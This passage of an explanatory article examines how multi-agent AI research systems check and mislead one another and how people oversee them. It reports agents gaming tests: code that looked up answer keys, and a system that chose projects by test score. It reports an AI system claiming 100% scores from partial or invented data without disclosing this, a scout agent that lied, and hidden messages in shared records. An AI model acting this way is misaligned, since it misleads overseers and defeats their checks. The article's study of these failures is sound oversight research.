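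If scores are normally distributed, submitting 100 equally good seeds instead of 1,000 reduces the luckiest seed's lead over the average by less than a quarter. Uncovering five answers takes only about five extra submissions.

Testing on somewhat different data didn't reliably expose the tricks either, because some patterns in the mathematics and coding data also held in the harder test sets. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each idea on entirely new datasets.

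Detailed feedback can also leak answers. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with recordings of Quran recitation in which each failure report included the expected answer. Before a second study, the researchers removed the answers from the reports and set aside 107 of the 258 recordings as a hidden test. An organiser who wants informative failure entries has to take similar care that they don't reveal answers.

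The software that manages the agents sometimes cherry-picks results itself by selecting projects on their test scores, which leaves no unused test data for checking the project it selects. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two automated research systems five candidate projects and asked which was best. They then swapped the test results so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that project before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

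### Unreliable sources and buried facts

Workers can also mislead one another. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

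As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy on the route task stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to a policy of ignoring a scout once two others had contradicted it. Agents can catch a bad source only if reports overlap, so it is worth having workers duplicate some of each other's effort.

The opposite mistake is to ignore a lone source who is right. Groups of four agents usually chose the worse of two options in the hidden-profile test, where the facts everyone knew favoured that option. Suppose all four agents know the same three advantages of option A, while option B has four equally important advantages, each known to a different agent. Each agent knows three reasons to choose A and only one to choose B, although the group has four reasons to choose B. If they vote on what they already know, all four will choose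 A.

More suspicion would help with the lying scout but make this second problem worse, because an agent that is the only one to hold a fact also looks like an outlier. Anthropic compares this with courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Including the evidence with each entry in a shared record helps here too.

Readers also have to find the entry. When Wen and colleagues developed their system, they tried keyword search, a remote search tool for agents, and a full local copy of everyone's findings. The local copy worked best because agents could come across findings they didn't know to look for.

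### Reviewers who ran the code

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, is the largest test of agents checking one another. Its 936 agents wrote 936 papers and reviewed each other's work. Most experiments used fairly small language models, so other agents could rerun them.

According to Maier, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections, though nobody had required them to. The number of errors they missed is unknown, so the corrections are better evidence that the agents were willing to correct mistakes than that they were able to find them. Audits that recalculated the main findings from saved output files reproduced every claim they tested.

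Reviewers who read only the text were much less useful. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which stated the limitation. If half of all drafts are faulty, their objection raises the chance that a draft is faulty only from 50% to 52%.

Reading the code worked better. One laboratory's agents had founded a journal, and when its reviewers were unavailable, the agent editor inspected the code of three papers awaiting review. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the right answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper, found that the answers had leaked and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was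 no longer statistically significant.

Another editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. Criticisms therefore need to be tested, just as results do, before others rely on them.

The agents were worst at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts reporting no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. The bad entry in the crash hunt, "The clock isn't the problem", contains the same mistake.

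Many of the agents ran on related models, so they shared blind spots. Torres reports a similar problem in a protein design competition, where Yue Shen's team used a separate reviewer agent. The reviewer helped, but couldn't guarantee correct results because the agents shared assumptions. MoltJournal, an experimental preprint server for agents, tries to draw its reviewers from different model families.

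### Few new ideas

The same study suggests that a group can check its results fairly well and still explore little. Its authors compared 125 of the agents' papers on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing old skills) with 166 human papers from leading conferences. Maier gives these figures:

| | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
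| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest earlier method | 11% | 76% |

The comparison favours the human papers, because conferences select for novelty and reject many submissions. A blinded comparison of 202 agent papers with matched human preprints, which had not gone through that selection, found a much smaller gap. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher on novelty on a ten-point scale, while the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher on rigour. However, these ratings came from two language models that saw only the text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups tested in the study failed a basic check with scrambled text. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replication.

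The agents rarely built long lines of work, as their chains of citations were no deeper than chance would produce. In controlled trials, they crowded around an early leader because they could see one another's scores. Scores alone can therefore narrow a search, a possibility that Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest left open.

### What a human overseer can learn from the record

A written record lets a person check a search without having watched it, but only if it includes more than conclusions. The number of attempts is especially easy to omit. If a useless method has a 1% chance of producing a given result, that result is fairly good evidence that the method works when the worker tried only one. If the worker tried 100 useless methods, at least one would produce the result 63% of the time. A final report that omits the number of attempts could look the same in both cases.

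Luo and colleagues found a more extreme omission. They had deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a sound method should have scored about 80% or 70% at most. In three of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100%. The system had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

The researchers then tested how well an AI auditor could detect four kinds of flaw, including misuse of test data and selective reporting. Half the projects had the flaw being tested for, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Given only the finished paper, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time. Given the logs and code too, it was right 74.0% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. These figures are only a rough guide to current systems, because the researchers planted some of the flaws themselves and the auditor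 was a 2025 model.

Wesley released the Station agents' raw dialogues and checking code along with their proofs. Wen and colleagues stored important logs where the agents couldn't accidentally delete them.

Nobody can read all of a very large record, so an overseer has to sample it. If 5% of entries are faulty, checking 50 at random finds at least one 92% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is faulty, the same check finds one just 5% of the time, even if the whole project depends on a faulty entry. Random checks can estimate overall quality, but an overseer should also check the entries that support the most other work. Reading for errors may not be enough, because a shared record can also carry messages between workers that its designers did not intend.

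When workers correct a faulty entry, they also have to recheck the conclusions based on it. In the crash hunt, engineers may have closed several branches because an entry ruled out the clock. If that entry is wrong, they have to reopen each of those branches. Zitnik proposes a record that links every result to the hypothesis behind it. With similar links between entries, workers could find and retest everything that relied on the faulty one.

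Even a complete and correct record can lack an explanation that people understand. Torres describes a new Polymath project in which mathematicians are trying to extract a readable proof from one that a computer has verified but nobody yet understands.
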